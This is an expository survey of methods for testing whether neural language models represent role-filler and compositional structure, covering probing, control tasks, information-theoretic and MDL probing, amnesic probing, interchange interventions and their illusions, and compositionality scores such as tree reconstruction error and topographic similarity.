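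Passive sentences can separate grammatical subjecthood from agency. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained similar probes on a multilingual BERT in 24 languages, leaving passive subjects out of the training data. They then tested the probes on passive subjects, such as the lawyer in "the lawyer was chased by a cat". A probe that detects only grammatical role should classify the lawyer as a subject, while one that detects agency should classify the lawyer as an object. The results were mixed. The probes were also more likely to classify animate nouns as subjects, even after the researchers controlled for grammatical role.

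Multilingual BERT may therefore represent a graded property that mixes grammar, agency and animacy. Or it may represent the three separately, and the probes may have blended them because they usually occurred together in training. Whatever the probes detected was not specific to one language, since a probe trained in one language classified subjects and objects in another with 82.61% accuracy on average.

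### Swapping agent and patient

Denning and colleagues tested whether sentences that describe the same event have similar vectors. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with its reversal, "the author saved the lawyer". They took each sentence's vector from the final full stop in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, and from a special summary token in BERT. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

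In all four models, the original was more similar to its reversal than to its passive, so the construction mattered more than who saved whom. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the original to be more similar to its passive. Shared words also strongly influenced the models' vectors. The reversal was closer to the original than "the attorney rescued the writer" was, although that sentence describes nearly the same event as the original.

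However, two sentence vectors can have a high cosine and still encode who did what to whom. In the worked example, the tensor products for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", written as lists, are (4, 3, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 3, 2). Their cosine is 0.93, but unbinding recovers both fillers exactly. A real hidden state could likewise encode roles in a small part of the vector, where larger differences between constructions mask them. What a model is trained for may also matter. Text-embedding models produce one vector for a whole text so that users can compare texts by meaning. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), role swaps misled such models in 20.84% of cases.

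Denning and colleagues looked for a role component with a second set of 1,200 sentences, in 12 constructions ranging from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". With only simple actives and passives, a classifier could work out who acted from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", but that rule doesn't work across all 12 constructions. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference between two sentence vectors whether the two sentences had the same giver and receiver or had them reversed. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

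Accuracy was mostly below 60%, with chance at 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the test used. This does not look like a representation of roles that is independent of syntax.

The roles were much easier to recover from BERT's attention heads. Each layer's self-attention has several heads, each with its own weights. Denning and colleagues gave the classifier these weights for the verb and nouns, one head at a time. With the best of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier was 79% accurate, and its accuracy was similar whether the two sentences had similar or very different constructions. In that head, the weight from the verb to the agent was higher than the weight from the verb to the patient in most constructions.

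These results are compatible with the high edge-probing scores. Edge probing reads the vectors of the verb and the noun, whereas Denning and colleagues' classifier read one vector for the whole sentence. Information about a noun's role may have stayed in the noun's vector without reaching the sentence vector. The classifier was also linear, so it could have missed roles encoded nonlinearly.

A model can also distinguish the roles without using them well to predict the verb. Lee and colleagues compared the sensible "which customer the waitress served" with the reversed "which waitress the customer served". Both nouns refer to people, so animacy does not help. The smallest GPT-2 did not make "served" reliably more probable in the sensible version, yet one of its attention heads gave the verb's subject an average weight of about 0.53 and the object only about 0.18. Larger models did better.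 A linear probe on the verb's vector could tell the two versions apart with about 70% accuracy in GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and 80% to 90% in the best layers of RoBERTa-large.

### One agent role or many

A probe can correctly label every agent without showing that the network has a single agent role. Imagine that a network uses these four vectors:

- "dogs" as agent: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "dogs" as patient: (0, 1, 0, 0)
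- "cats" as agent: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- "cats" as patient: (0, 0, 0, 1)

A linear probe that adds the first and third numbers and subtracts the second and fourth gives 1 for both agents and −1 for both patients. The network might have four unrelated codes grouped only by the probe's label, like the John-subject and Mary-object features that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered. But the same vectors are also the tensor products of the nouns (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the agent role (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1), and on that description both agents share a role vector.

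The probe would be equally accurate under either description. A test on an unseen combination can distinguish them, because if all four pairs follow a common rule, the vectors for three of them determine the vector for the fourth.

Verbs raise the same problem, since a network might represent chasers, savers and punchers without representing agents in general. Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek (2024), in *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*, separated these possibilities in humans by trying to predict brain activity from a sentence's nouns alone, from nouns in general roles (a musician as agent), and from nouns in roles tied to a type of event. In one frontal language area, the event-specific description captured information that the nouns alone did not. Researchers who train probes on a general "agent" label usually skip this comparison.

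Some evidence does favour the reuse of role codes across words. The transfer between languages in *Deep Subjecthood* would be hard to explain if each noun had an unrelated code, although what transfers is partly grammatical. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compared a language model's intermediate states with role words such as "agent" and "recipient". When the model was predicting a participant with a particular role, its state was closest to the matching role word after the researchers subtracted each role word's average score. Without this subtraction, the matching word did not always score highest.

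Individual neurons that respond to agents, whichever word names them, would be another sign of a shared role. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for such neurons in four small transformers trained from scratch. They first checked that training on text alone had produced information about roles. With the transformer layers frozen, probes scored between 36.4 and 44.7 F1, compared with 24.2 to 26.1 for the same networks with random weights.

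They then disabled the neurons that seemed most selective for agents and trained the models to identify roles. Scores for agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. These numbers come from single training runs, and the smallest model had scored only 2.9 to begin with. Repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of models, also showed the change from harm to benefit. If those larger models have a shared agent role, it does not seem to depend on a few dedicated neurons.

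Evidence about reuse across verbs is less favourable. Lee and colleagues compared the waitress sentences with pairs like "the meal was devoured" and "the meal was devouring", in which the form of the verb makes the meal the patient or the agent. People's early brain responses to the two kinds of role change are alike, but the language models were far more sensitive to the change of verb form. Lee and colleagues infer that the models do not use one shared process for roles. This is uncertain because the ending "-ed" or "-ing" was an extra cue that the waitress sentences lacked.

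New verbs provide a more direct test because a model cannot already have stored which nouns are usually their subjects and objects. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which BERT-family models were given a new verb in active sentences whose nouns were equally plausible as subject or object. The models did not extend what they had learned about the verb to passive sentences.

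For nouns, a newer result points the other way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fitted a role-filler formula to an 8-billion-parameter model's sentence vectors while withholding certain nouns from subject or object position. The formula still accounted for 93.5% of the variation in the vectors for sentences containing the withheld combinations.

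## Telling the network's structure from the tester's

Every result so far depends on a probe, linear map or fitted formula that the experimenters trained. Training adjusts such a tool until its output matches the expected structure. A flexible enough tool may produce a match even if the network neither arranges its vectors according to that structure nor uses it.

Kulmizev and Nivre describe two warnings from research on syntax. In one experiment, a probe recovered dependency trees with considerable accuracy from language models whose training text had scrambled word order. In another, researchers fitted the structural probe to two styles of dependency tree, which differ in whether function words such as "of" can be heads. On some treebanks the probe recovered both styles about equally well, so its success there gave no reason to attribute one style rather than the other to the network.

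### Probes that learn the task themselves

A word's part of speech is mostly predictable from the word alone. A probe could therefore identify the word from its hidden state and give the part of speech it has memorised for that word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way. They built a control task by giving every distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

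"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's high score on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

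Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6%), but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that relies on memorised tags.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) dispute this measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words partly by memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that obtains the labels by prompting the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, so selectivity would have ranked it the worst in the study, although other tests had favoured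 it. Hidden states help to predict the random labels because they identify the word, whereas the control task assumes that they contribute nothing.

A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state into a model's computation would succeed. Success depended partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts. For semantic roles, the obvious shortcut is to guess a noun's usual role, so the non-prototypical nouns of Papadimitriou and colleagues are a useful test.

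### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. If probing measures how much a representation R reveals about a property T, the natural quantity is the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of R. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and no computation can add information about T that the sentence lacked. Nor does BERT lose any, because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so an ideal reader could recover the sentence from them. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

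An encrypted sentence likewise contains all of its grammar, which anyone with the key can recover. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, and researchers estimating information should use the most powerful probe they can train.

In practice, probes still vary in how much information they extract. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more multilingual BERT reveals about dependency relation labels than context-free word vectors do, in 11 languages. The largest gain they report is in English, where BERT added 12% of the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits. The context-free vectors left 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what remained. For parts of speech, BERT seemed to contain less information than the context-free vectors in six languages, which the theory rules out. The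 probes had too little training data to extract all the information.

The theorem does not refute the role-filler hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about how information is arranged, not how much there is. A tensor product representation and an arbitrary codebook can both record exactly who chased whom. But the theorem does mean that role-filler structure cannot be inferred from decodability alone. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing should instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, and called for a rigorous definition of that ease.

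One candidate had appeared shortly before. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without any compression, and both then train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions let her compress the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total length is

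$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1),$$

where $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

Suppose that 100 nouns are each an agent or a patient. Without a probe, the labels take one bit each to encode, or 100 bits in total. If ten labels are enough to train a probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 90 labels take about 0.15 bits each, and the total falls to about 24 bits. If the probe must be trained on most of the nouns before it improves on guessing, the total stays near 100 bits, however accurate the probe eventually becomes.

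On ELMo's context-free layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a description length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion about this layer in eight of ten settings, while description length led to the right one in all ten.

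Encoding the semantic role labels took 381 kilobits with context-free vectors, 365 with a network whose upper layers had random weights, and 212 with the trained network. A second calculation, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 411, 306 and 228. The two methods give different estimates of how much a random network helps, but both show that training made roles considerably easier for the probe to extract. The network's own later layers may use the vectors differently.

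### Information the network does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from BERT's hidden states to test whether the network used it. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from those states, then used projection to remove the directions the classifier relied on. For example, if only the first number of (3, 5, 2) carries the property, projection gives (0, 5, 2). They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's output layer and checked whether it still predicted the right words.

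Any deletion does some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output layer to see whether performance recovered.

A linear probe on BERT predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common answer. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information from the last layer, BERT's word prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT was not using the information there. Deleting it from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when BERT had to guess hidden words. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, although six is too few to establish much.

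BERT does appear to use dependency labels to predict words, but most of the accuracy drop first measured after deleting them came from deleting other information as well. The original procedure removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two methods that remove only 41 directions. Accuracy was then 79.5% or 86.8%, compared with about 94% after removing 41 random directions.

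A 2026 study of phrases such as "red car" found a gap between what probes could read and how models answered. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, gave 12 models three tests:

- whether adding an adjective preserves an inference ("set a new record" implies "set a record", but an "alleged thief" may not be a thief)
- whether an adjective carries over to a broader category (a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal)
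- whether a compound names a kind of the thing it mentions (a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not)

Linear probes on the first two tests, and similarities between vectors on the third, gave results consistently above chance. The models' answers were much less stable. On the first test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 78.0, but the version further trained to follow instructions scored 18.0. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.6 with 7 billion parameters but 12.6 with 14 billion.

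Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but do not reliably act on it. However, some of the swings in the scores may reflect a change in which answer a model gives by default. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the second test, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every item when half the correct answers are "yes". Three models also had identical scores of 78.49 on the first test. Dhar and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so their results cannot show whether the models did not use the information or used it and then went wrong at a later stage.

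Interchange interventions can address that question because they replace a value instead of deleting it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network that receives two pairs of items and determines whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the items in the first pair match, then combines that result with the second pair.

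The inputs A A B C and A B C C each have one matching pair and one non-matching pair, so the correct answer to both is "no". The experimenter runs the network on both inputs and copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly records whether the left pair matches from the second run into the first. The first run should then treat neither pair as matching and answer "yes". This is a strong prediction because neither original run gives that answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

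The relevant part of the state may be spread across many units. A method called distributed alignment search therefore trains a rotation of the hidden state so that a few of the new coordinates carry the hypothesised variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with their values from another input and rotates the state back. Like a probe, the rotation is trained by the experimenter.

### Interventions that create their own effect

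*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that swapping part of a hidden state can produce the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. A toy network of the kind it describes has three hidden units. For an input x, their values are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit varies with x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because its value is always 0, so the third unit alone determines the output.

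For x = 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5) and 5. If we swap only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which involves only the first two units, we change the first state by part of the difference between the two. That difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along the direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the first state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for x = 5, even though the network doesn't use that direction to compute its answer. The swap used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

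Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In this example, removing it leaves (0, 1, 0). The two states do not differ along that direction, so the effect disappears. A tester can also check whether the remaining part varies at all between ordinary inputs.

The illusion also occurs in language models. A common test describes two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone. The model should predict "Juana". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that swapping one illusory direction in a layer's output reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping that layer's whole output increased it by 8%. A larger effect from the part than from the whole can suggest an illusion but doesn't prove one. The direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect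 than swapping the whole state at its location. Limiting the size of the edit does not prevent the illusion. In the toy example, the edit (2, 2, 0) is only half as long as the natural difference (4, 0, 4). Some researchers reply that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful, but such effects are poor evidence for how a network ordinarily represents a role or filler.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

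Rotations can only find variables that lie along straight directions, so they can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Allowing any reversible map between hidden states and the variables of the hypothesised algorithm removes this limit, but Sutter and colleagues proved that it also makes the test uninformative. If a network solves a task and a few fairly mild conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some map aligns the network with it perfectly. One condition, which Pimentel and colleagues also relied on, is that different inputs always give different hidden states. Each state then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can attach whatever value the algorithm would compute for that input. Another condition is that every possible output is reachable from some hidden state, which lets the map send each swapped state to one that produces the predicted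 answer.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in experiments on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the Juana-and-Kristi task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was essentially perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, it was close to perfect only for the trained model.

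Restricting the map in advance therefore makes the result somewhat informative, but the choice of restriction is itself an assumption about how networks encode variables. In the third layer of the equality network, non-linear maps still worked, but linear maps worked much less well. Either the network encoded the variable non-linearly and the linear maps missed it, or the non-linear maps constructed it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A sensible precaution is to apply the same map to a network with random weights, since a method that succeeds there cannot show what training produced.

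Testing on new inputs also helps, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will generalise. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples built in the same way as the training ones, and the maps for random networks still passed. A harder test withholds whole role-filler pairs, as in the experiment that kept certain nouns out of subject or object position, and compares the formula's predictions for those pairs with a baseline.

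## Scoring compositionality: tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity

A probe recovers one property at a time, such as whether a noun is the agent. Researchers have also tried to measure how closely the representation of a whole input follows from representations of its parts. Two common scores are tree reconstruction error, which measures how well the representations can be rebuilt from parts, and topographic similarity, which compares the distances between representations with the distances between inputs. Both can be applied to hidden states, but much of the evidence about them comes from games in which two neural networks develop a code to describe objects to each other. These games are convenient because the experimenter knows what each message describes.

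### Rebuilding representations from parts

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) defined the tree reconstruction error (TRE). The experimenter starts with a set of inputs and, for each input, the network's representation and a derivation. A derivation is a tree that shows how the input is built from primitives, its smallest parts. For a picture of a red square, the derivation is the pair ⟨red, square⟩.

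The experimenter also chooses a distance δ and a composition function ∗, which turns two representations into one. Each primitive gets an adjustable vector η, and the composition function combines these vectors according to the derivation, so that the composed representation of ⟨red, square⟩ is $\eta_{\text{red}} ∗ \eta_{\text{square}}$. Fitting adjusts the primitives' vectors until the composed representations lie as close as possible to the real ones. If $f(x_i)$ is the network's representation of input i and $\hat f_\eta(d_i)$ is the one composed from its derivation, then

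$$\mathrm{TRE} = \min_{\eta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_\eta(d_i)\big).$$

A low TRE means that the representations are nearly compositional, given that derivation and that composition function.

Suppose a network represents each of four pictures by a single number:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 8 |

If the composition function is addition, the values red = 0, blue = 3, square = 3 and circle = 5 reproduce all four numbers, so the TRE is 0.

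If the code for the blue circle changes from 8 to 12, the codes for the red square and blue circle add up to 15, while those for the red circle and blue square add up to 11. In an additive code, these sums must be equal because both contain each primitive once. To close the gap of 4, the fitted numbers must differ from the real ones by at least 4 in total, so the mean absolute error over the four pictures rises to 1.

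### Comparing distances

Topographic similarity requires no fitting. For every pair of inputs, one measures the distance between their meanings and the distance between their representations. The score is the correlation between these two lists of distances, usually Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the distances in each list are ranked.

Topographic similarity comes from research on how languages evolve. In *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, Brighton and Kirby (2006) treated a language as a mapping from meanings to signals and observed that similar meanings tend to have similar signals, as in "large olive pike" and "large olive tench". They simulated a chain of learners. Each learner saw some of the previous learner's signals and worked out signals for new meanings from the three nearest examples. The first language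 was random, but regularities appeared as it passed from learner to learner. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), researchers began using the score to study neural networks' codes in 2018.

For objects with attributes, the distance between two meanings is usually the Hamming distance, which is the number of attributes that differ. The original four codes give these distances:

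| Pair | Attributes that differ | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 3 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 3 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 5 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 1 |

The two pairs that differ in both attributes have the largest and the smallest distance between codes. These two distances have an average rank of 3.5, the same as the distances for the other four pairs, so the topographic similarity is 0 even though the TRE is perfect. Changing 8 to 12, which raised the TRE, leaves the topographic similarity at 0.

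The scores disagree because the effects of colour and shape can cancel out. Blue adds 3 to the code and circle adds 2. Going from red square to blue circle adds both, but going from red circle to blue square adds 3 and subtracts 2. A TRE of 0 requires only that each primitive always makes the same contribution. A high topographic similarity also requires that changing more attributes moves the code further. If colour and shape still moved the code by 3 and 2 units, but at right angles to each other, the TRE would still be 0 and the topographic similarity would be 0.87. It would not reach 1 because changing colour would move the code further than changing shape, while the Hamming distance counts the two changes equally. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) also warns that the score can be below 1 even for a perfect code.

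Andreas proved that the two measures are connected in one direction. If no input has an error above ε, and the primitives' vectors are suitably scaled, then the distance between two representations is at most the distance between their derivations plus 2ε. Similar derivations therefore cannot have very different representations, but very different derivations can still have similar representations, as with the codes 5 and 6 for the red circle and the blue square.

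A high topographic similarity does not guarantee a low TRE either. For example, a network could place the red square at (3, 0, 1), the blue circle at (−3, 0, 1), the red circle at (0, 3, −1) and the blue square at (0, −3, −1). Pairs that differ in one attribute are all about 4.7 apart, and pairs that differ in both are 6 apart, so the topographic similarity is 1. In an additive code, the red square and blue circle would have the same sum as the red circle and blue square. Here the sums are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), and the additive TRE is 1.

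### Choosing the composition function

Addition ignores order, so it is too restrictive as a composition function for sentences, but a function that can take any form is too permissive. If every input has its own derivation, the function can be a lookup table that returns the network's vector for each derivation. Andreas points out that the TRE is then 0 for any network. In the changed example, the table would list 12 under ⟨blue, circle⟩. Much the same problem arises when an unrestricted map is used to match any network to any algorithm.

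A learned linear function is a compromise. It multiplies the vector of the first part by a matrix A and that of the second part by a matrix B:

$$\theta ∗ \theta' = A\theta + B\theta'.$$

Fitting this function is equivalent to fitting a tensor product, apart from a constant. The tensor product formula for two fillers is $W(f_1 \otimes r_1 + f_2 \otimes r_2) + c$. Since the role vectors are the same for every input, $W(f_1 \otimes r_1)$ is linear in $f_1$ and can be written as $Af_1$, and $W(f_2 \otimes r_2)$ can likewise be written as $Bf_2$. The formula then becomes $Af_1 + Bf_2 + c$, which is the linear function above plus the constant $c$. Conversely, if the role vectors are linearly independent, then for any $A$ and $B$ there is a $W$ that produces them.

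In a deeper tree, the function applies repeatedly, so the left part of the left part is multiplied by AA and the right part of the left part by AB. Each position in the tree has its own matrix, which serves as its role. Researchers who fit a tensor product to hidden states are calculating a TRE with this kind of composition function. Plain addition is the special case in which all positions have the same role, as in a bag of words.

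Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, show how much the choice matters. They made nine codes for objects with one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes. The simplest had one symbol for each colour and one for each shape, and two others assigned messages at random. The remaining six were compositional in less obvious ways. One had no word for "circle" and expressed it as "not box". Another numbered the colours and shapes and sent the difference between the two numbers followed by their sum. Korbak and colleagues call such codes non-trivial because the meaning of a message is not simply the overlap of its symbols' meanings, just as "good cook" does not mean someone who is both good and a cook.

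Of seven metrics, only TRE with a linear composition function gave high compositionality scores to all six non-trivial codes. Most of the others gave high scores only to the simplest ones, such as negation. But when the composition function was a neural network with 50 hidden units, even the random codes had a low TRE, meaning that they too scored as compositional.

It may seem surprising that a linear function can handle a symbol that depends on a sum. The reason is that the fitted vector contains a score for each possible symbol, and the highest score determines the prediction. For colour number c and shape number s, let the score of symbol k be

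$$2kc + 2ks - k^2.$$

This is the sum of a contribution from the colour and one from the shape, with the last term included in either one, and it is highest when k = c + s. So TRE's success here also depends on how the experimenters turned vectors into symbols.

Researchers disagree about whether such codes should count as compositional. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) describes a narrower notion, "naïve compositionality", in which each symbol refers to a part of the input regardless of context. A symbol for the sum of a colour and a shape does not meet this definition. For hidden states, the equivalent question is whether a role-filler analysis should use the attributes people would name or whatever attributes make the analysis succeed.

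### Low error without much content

Andreas applied TRE to a network that sees two pictures of digits with something in common, such as a black background, and decides whether a third picture shares it. During training, the network's TRE and the mutual information between its inputs and representations first rose and then fell. Across ten training runs, the two had a correlation of 0.70. Andreas interprets the fall as consistent with the network discarding irrelevant information and finding a compositional code. TRE was also low at the start of training, when the representations hardly distinguished the inputs, so a low score can mean either that a code is compositional or that it carries little information about the inputs.

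Another experiment compared TRE with people's ratings of how compositional two-word phrases are. The vectors came from an older kind of model that learns one fixed vector for each word or phrase from the contexts it occurs in. With addition as the composition function, phrases that people rated as less compositional tended to have a higher TRE (the correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34). Errors were among the lowest for "polo shirt" and "research project" and among the highest for "lip service" and "nest egg".

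In the last experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about two objects, each with two attributes, with a third of the possible combinations held out of training. Codes with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of 0.50), as one would expect if compositional codes generalise better. But they also performed worse overall (a correlation of 0.57 between TRE and reward), largely because many low TRE scores came from useless codes, such as sending the same message every time. Such codes show no gap because they perform equally badly on training and new objects.

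### Compositionality and generalisation

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) examined the link between compositionality and generalisation more systematically. A sender network described an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a receiver network had to identify every value from the message. The test objects were new combinations of familiar values.

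Besides topographic similarity, they used two scores of their own. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message carries information about only one attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_j^1) - I(s_j; a_j^2)}{H(s_j)}.$$

Here L is the length of the messages, $s_j$ is the symbol in position j, and H is its entropy, which measures in bits how much it varies. I is the mutual information, and the symbol is most informative about attribute $a_j^1$ and second most informative about $a_j^2$. In the four-picture example, if the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, each position scores (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. But if the four messages are the single symbols 3, 5, 6 and 8, the symbol gives one bit about colour and one about shape, and its entropy is two bits. The score is then (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, even though the same code has an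 additive TRE of 0, the best possible.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same calculation but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message. It is high for codes in which order doesn't affect meaning, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats". One miniature language of this kind scored 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, 0.43 on positional disentanglement and 0.75 on topographic similarity.

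Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether any of the three scores correlated with accuracy on new combinations in 141 experimental settings. They found a significant correlation in only four, about what chance would produce with three tests per setting at the 1% level. Most settings had no more than ten training runs, so the tests could have missed moderate correlations. But the individual codes also suggest that the scores predict generalisation poorly. In one setting with two attributes of 100 values each, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. The number of possible objects was a much better predictor of generalisation, with a correlation of 0.86.

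Still, 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50% of those that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% on topographic similarity. New receivers also learned higher-scoring codes faster, although Kharitonov and Baroni dispute that ease of learning depends on compositionality. These results mean that success on new combinations cannot by itself show that a network's code is compositional, at least as these scores define it.

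A low score is also weak evidence against compositionality, because each score favours a particular kind of code. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and free word order reduce topographic similarity, although natural languages have both. Natural languages also have endings that express several things at once, so *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) recalculates topographic similarity with pairs of attributes merged into one and keeps the highest result. A high score can mislead too. In *CtD* (2026), one of the five metrics compared gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a method's messages about a non-compositional dataset.

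### Phrases in language models

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, used a version of TRE to test how BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 represent 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank. They divided each phrase into two parts according to its syntactic tree, then tried to predict the model's vector for the phrase from its vectors for the parts. They got the vectors for the parts by running the model on each part separately, which makes the test stricter than Andreas's method, where the vectors for primitives are fitted to the data.

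The best composition function in most cases was a weighted sum plus a constant. For one kind of BERT vector, the fitted formula was

$$r(\text{green eggs and ham}) \approx 12\, r(\text{green eggs}) + 20\, r(\text{and ham}) + \beta.$$

The second part generally had more weight than the first. The raw similarity between predicted and real vectors was high, partly because all these models' vectors point in roughly similar directions. Liu and Neubig therefore compared the prediction's distance from the correct phrase with its distance from a random phrase.

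The different weights make the formula sensitive to the order of the parts, but they are a very limited kind of role. In tensor product terms, the role vectors are the single numbers 12 and 20. Two single numbers are never linearly independent, so no linear operation can recover both parts exactly from their sum. The fit is evidence that phrase vectors resemble mixtures of the vectors for their parts, but it doesn't show that the parts occupy separable roles.

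Liu and Neubig also asked people to rate the compositionality of about 1,000 phrases, including idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical pattern. The models' scores agreed poorly with these ratings. The highest correlation was 0.19, for RoBERTa, and several were close to zero. In comparisons between idioms and their matched phrases, the best model gave the idiom the lower score only 60% of the time.

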